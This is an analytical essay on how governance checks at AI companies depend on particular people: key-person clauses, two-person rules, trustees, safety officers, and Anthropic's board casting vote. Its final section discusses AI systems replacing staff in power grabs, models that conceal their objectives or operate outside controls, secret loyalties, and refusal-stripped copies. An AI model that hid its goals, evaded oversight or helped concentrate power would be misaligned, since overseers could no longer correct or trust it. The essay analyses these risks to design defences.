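A company can lose a safety check, as well as a product, when key people leave. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

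Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse. Shares that vest over four years give a safety officer a reason to stay, but also a reason to want a high share price. Protecting a founder from dismissal stops investors from punishing caution, but also from correcting the founder's mistakes. Short terms let trustees drop a colleague whose loyalties have shifted, but they also create vacancies and remove people who have just learned how the company works. Extra approvers guard against one person's bad judgment, but the absence of any one of them can hold up a decision.

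### Fund managers, missile crews and successors

Investors in a private equity fund commit their money for about ten years to a few people they trust, and the fund's contract names those people. If enough of them leave, die or stop working full time on the fund, a standard key-person clause suspends new investments. The fund can still look after the companies it owns and usually finish deals it has already signed. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents fund investors, recommended in its 2011 principles that the suspension become permanent unless investors vote within 180 days to lift it.

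An AI company could adopt a similar clause. If the chief executive or the safety officer left, the company could keep serving its existing models, but it could not start a large training run or release a stronger model until the board and an outside body had approved a successor. This would prevent a rushed decision while nobody was clearly in charge.

However, the clause would make a chief executive harder to dismiss, because the dismissal would also freeze the company's most valuable work. A chief executive who feared dismissal might ask for the clause for that reason. The clause also wouldn't help if the chief executive stayed and made bad decisions. The association's principles treat that as a separate problem and recommend letting investors with three-quarters of the money remove a manager without proving fault.

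The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons guards against bad judgment and betrayal by the people who handle them. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch also normally needs a second crew in another centre. If the same rule applied to decisions about an AI model, the second person to sign would have to be able to interpret the model's test results.

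The two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires two people to carry out a launch order, but a US president can give that order without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the training and later discharged him. Access controls on a model's weights can have the same gap. They stop an engineer from copying the weights alone, but they may not stop a chief executive from ordering two engineers to copy them.

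Most large companies rely on succession plans. When Jim Cantalupo, the chief executive of McDonald's, died suddenly in April 2004, the board named Charlie Bell as his successor the same day. Bell was soon diagnosed with cancer, and the board replaced him that November. Both changes went smoothly because the company had other senior managers ready to take over. OpenAI's board also named a successor immediately in 2023, but it went through two interim chief executives in three days because the staff wanted Altman back. A succession plan may not fix bad judgment either, since leaders who choose their own successors often choose people who think as they do.

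### What sudden deaths reveal about founders

Chief executives often leave because the company is doing badly or they have found a better job, so it is hard to tell how much the departure itself mattered. It is easier to tell after a sudden death, which is closer to a random experiment.

Johnson, Magee, Nagarajan and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, examined 53 such deaths. Share prices showed no clear reaction on average, but they tended to rise when the executive had founded the company. A founder's death can release a large block of votes and make a takeover possible, which investors usually like. Hayes and Schaefer (1999), in *How Much Are Differences in Managerial Ability Worth?*, found that shares rose by an average of 3.8% after 29 sudden deaths and fell by an average of 1.5% when 101 companies lost a manager to another firm.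 Rivals try to hire good managers, whereas sudden deaths are unrelated to ability, so the gap suggests that ability matters.

In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2013) studied young Norwegian firms after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs. On average, the firms lost about 60% of their sales and 17% of their jobs, and the damage lasted for years. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) found that Danish companies' profits suffered when their chief executives were in hospital, especially in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff. The absence of other senior executives had no similar effect.

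The leading AI companies resemble both groups. They are growing fast and depend on skilled staff, so losing a chief executive would probably hurt them. But some also have founders who are very hard to remove, and investors may be more willing to see such a founder go. The evidence is too thin to say which effect would be larger, because the share-price studies include few founders and most of the Norwegian firms were tiny. The evidence is also purely financial. A successor who released dangerous models faster might raise the share price, so these studies can justify an emergency plan but can't show whether a founder or a successor would be safer.

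### The same problems in each mechanism

Every mechanism for controlling a powerful model depends on particular people, though not in the same way.

| Mechanism | They leave or die | They judge badly | Their interests change | Nobody can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger clauses | A clear written test survives; a vague one may lose the people who understood it | A wrong finding moves rights too early or too late | They may declare whatever pays best | The clause moves rights and leaves the leader in place |
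| Multi-party sign-off | Approvals stall, or a deputy signs | Other approvers may catch the mistake | An approver may want promotion or a higher share price | A chief executive can often replace a junior approver, but not the reverse |
| Trustees | A vacancy can lose them their board majority | They may choose weak directors | They may want a job at the company | They choose their own successors |
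| Nonprofit control | The foundation appoints a new director | The safety committee may catch managers' mistakes | The foundation's wealth depends on the company | Staff may follow a dismissed chief executive |
| Golden shares | The next official may use the veto differently | The company may have no appeal | The holder may trade consent for favours | Usually only an election or a superior can replace the holder |
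| Founder stock | Control passes to heirs, co-founders or other shareholders | Other shareholders can't outvote the founder | The founder's votes stay the same | The votes themselves prevent removal |

A golden share can depend on one person even though a government holds it. U.S. Steel's charter names Donald Trump as the person who must consent while he is president. A trigger based on a date depends least on individuals, but it doesn't adjust if a model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected.

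Anthropic's founder share spreads the risk across seven people. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan. That may be true today, but the share will keep its votes even if the founders become less suited to the role. It expires once too few founders remain, which could take a long time. If each founder has an independent 5% chance of leaving the holding company each year, the chance that fewer than three will remain is about 10% after ten years and 51% after 20.

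### The people inside the checks

The bodies meant to reduce dependence on a founder are often very small. Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, and Zinner reports that they can serve any number of one-year terms. From August to October 2026, the trust had only three members, so any two were a majority. One of the five seats was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, and with four members, two can block an appointment.

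The trustees must also give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, and Anthropic names her in the prospectus as the board's chair. The notice gives her, as one of the managers being supervised, a chance to object before a new supervisor arrives, but it doesn't let her veto the appointment.

*The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died suddenly. The effect depended on how independent the director was and on the makeup of the rest of the board. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only directors of OpenAI's foundation who are not also directors of the company. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker. If either left, the foundation would have only one director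 who is not also a director of the company.

A change in a director's interests is harder to notice than a vacancy on the board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many of the foundation's directors also on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A director's interests could change in this way without the director breaking a rule or even realising it.

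Safety officers usually work for the executive they are supposed to check. At Anthropic, Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. Popular AI lists both among the seven founders who hold the Class F share. A founder may find it easier than an ordinary employee to refuse a chief executive, but is also less independent of the company. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework let the company's leadership both appoint the Safety Advisory Group and reject its advice.

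Financial auditing has a better arrangement. Since 2002, US law has required the board's audit committee, rather than the chief executive, to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's outside auditor. An AI company could likewise let a committee of outside directors appoint the safety officer, set the officer's pay and approve any dismissal. The officer would still need the staff's cooperation, but wouldn't have to fear being fired for delaying a model.

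### A tied vote at Anthropic

Before Anthropic's share offering, one empty board seat could change who decided a vote. While Jay Kreps's seat was empty, the trust had chosen three of the six directors, and the other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. loops reports that the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

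If the two groups disagreed and everyone voted, the results would have been:

| Board | The trust's directors propose pausing a model | The chief executive proposes loosening the safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 4 |
| One trust seat empty, no casting vote | Fails, 3 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 3 |
| One trust seat empty, with the casting vote | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes, 4 to 3 |

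The empty seat by itself takes away the trust's power to order a pause, because a tied motion fails. The casting vote also lets the chief executive's side pass its own proposals over the objections of the trust's directors. One resignation therefore shifts control from the trust to the chief executive's side.

On 8 July 2026, while the seat was empty, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research, a change that needed the board's approval. There is no sign that the directors disagreed, but if they had split evenly, the chief executive could have decided the matter himself, unless his role in proposing the change counted as a conflict of interest.

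The trust's three directors had some ways to resist. By default in Delaware, a quorum is a majority of all board seats, so the other three directors could not have held a valid meeting without them. But a boycott would have been drastic and could not have paused a model that managers were already using. On a motion to dismiss the chief executive, his conflict of interest would have barred him from using his casting vote. The motion would still have failed 3 to 3 if he had used his ordinary vote, but it would have passed 3 to 2 if he had stayed away from the meeting.

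Filling the seat would not always have been enough under the earlier rules. According to loops, previous versions of the certificate said that certain decisions, listed in a private agreement, needed the support of either Razavi or 61% of the directors. Four directors out of seven are only 57%. The September version dropped this rule, though loops thought the private agreement probably still gave Razavi some powers.

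It is unclear whether the new charter Anthropic adopted when the offering closed kept the casting vote. The front page of the prospectus explains who elects the directors but not what happens when they tie. A tied motion fails if the charter dropped the casting vote, but if the charter kept it, the chief executive could still gain control whenever a trust-appointed director resigns, falls ill or has to abstain. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' new shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, but those are shareholder votes, which can't settle a tie between directors.

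Anthropic could suspend any casting vote while one of the trust's seats is empty. That would restore the trust's power to block a proposal, but not its power to order a pause. To restore the power to order a pause, the charter could let the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote, since Delaware allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others. The trust would then have less reason to fill the seat quickly, so the extra vote should expire after perhaps 60 days.

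### When the staff are AI systems

Until now, even a founder with every vote has needed researchers to train the model and engineers to run it, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn a regulator. This is starting to change. Nolan quotes Anthropic's prospectus as stating that the company's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

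*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a power grab needs, and this possibility makes dependence on a few leaders look much more dangerous. The argument depends on two assumptions: that AI systems would obey whoever controlled them more reliably than employees obey a boss, and that one person or a small group could gain that control without others in the company knowing. If this is right, a leader with bad judgment or changed interests could do things that the staff would once have prevented.

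The more people a harmful project needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part or report it. If it needs 50 employees, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, there is about an 8% chance that none of them does. If AI systems replace 47 of them, the chance that none of the remaining three does is about 86%.

A company's leader would face police, courts, armies and rivals with their own AI systems, which is a good reason to doubt that one executive could easily seize a country. These outside checks are much weaker for decisions about a model, because copying the weights or starting a secret training run needs nobody outside the company, and governments and rivals might find out only afterwards.

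Another reply is that the systems might not be so obedient. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could operate outside its controls and that they have become better at concealing their objectives. But a model that disobeys its owner doesn't necessarily protect anyone else, because it might refuse a harmless order and carry out a harmful one.

Human staff aren't always a good check. In 2023 OpenAI's employees, many of whom had money at stake, threatened to resign and brought back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. If AI systems had been able to do their work, the threat would have been weaker and the board might have won. So obedient AI could make a chief executive easier to remove, provided that the board controls the computers. If the chief executive controls them, he or she may no longer need employees, and the board loses the people who might have carried out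 its orders.

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. The model may decline openly, but it shouldn't sabotage human oversight, since a model that resisted correction would be dangerous in other ways.

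Relying on models to refuse has two weaknesses. First, a thousand copies of one model will mostly make the same choice, so a leader who finds one wording that works may get all of them to help. Second, companies often make versions without the usual refusals for testing or research, and anyone who controls training can remove the refusals from another copy. A company should therefore tightly control such versions and require several people to approve their use. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends checking models for secret loyalties, where a model has been trained to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone.

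Those who check the leader's power also need information that the leader can't edit. A company could automatically send records of its largest internal AI projects to trustees or outside evaluators, so anyone starting a secret project would also have to tamper with the records. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but this protection becomes less useful as fewer employees see the work.

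*AI-Enabled Coups* also proposes giving several parties access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. If each party had its own copy of the weights, thieves would have more places to steal them from. The company could instead give the others access over the internet, but then whoever runs its servers could cut them off.
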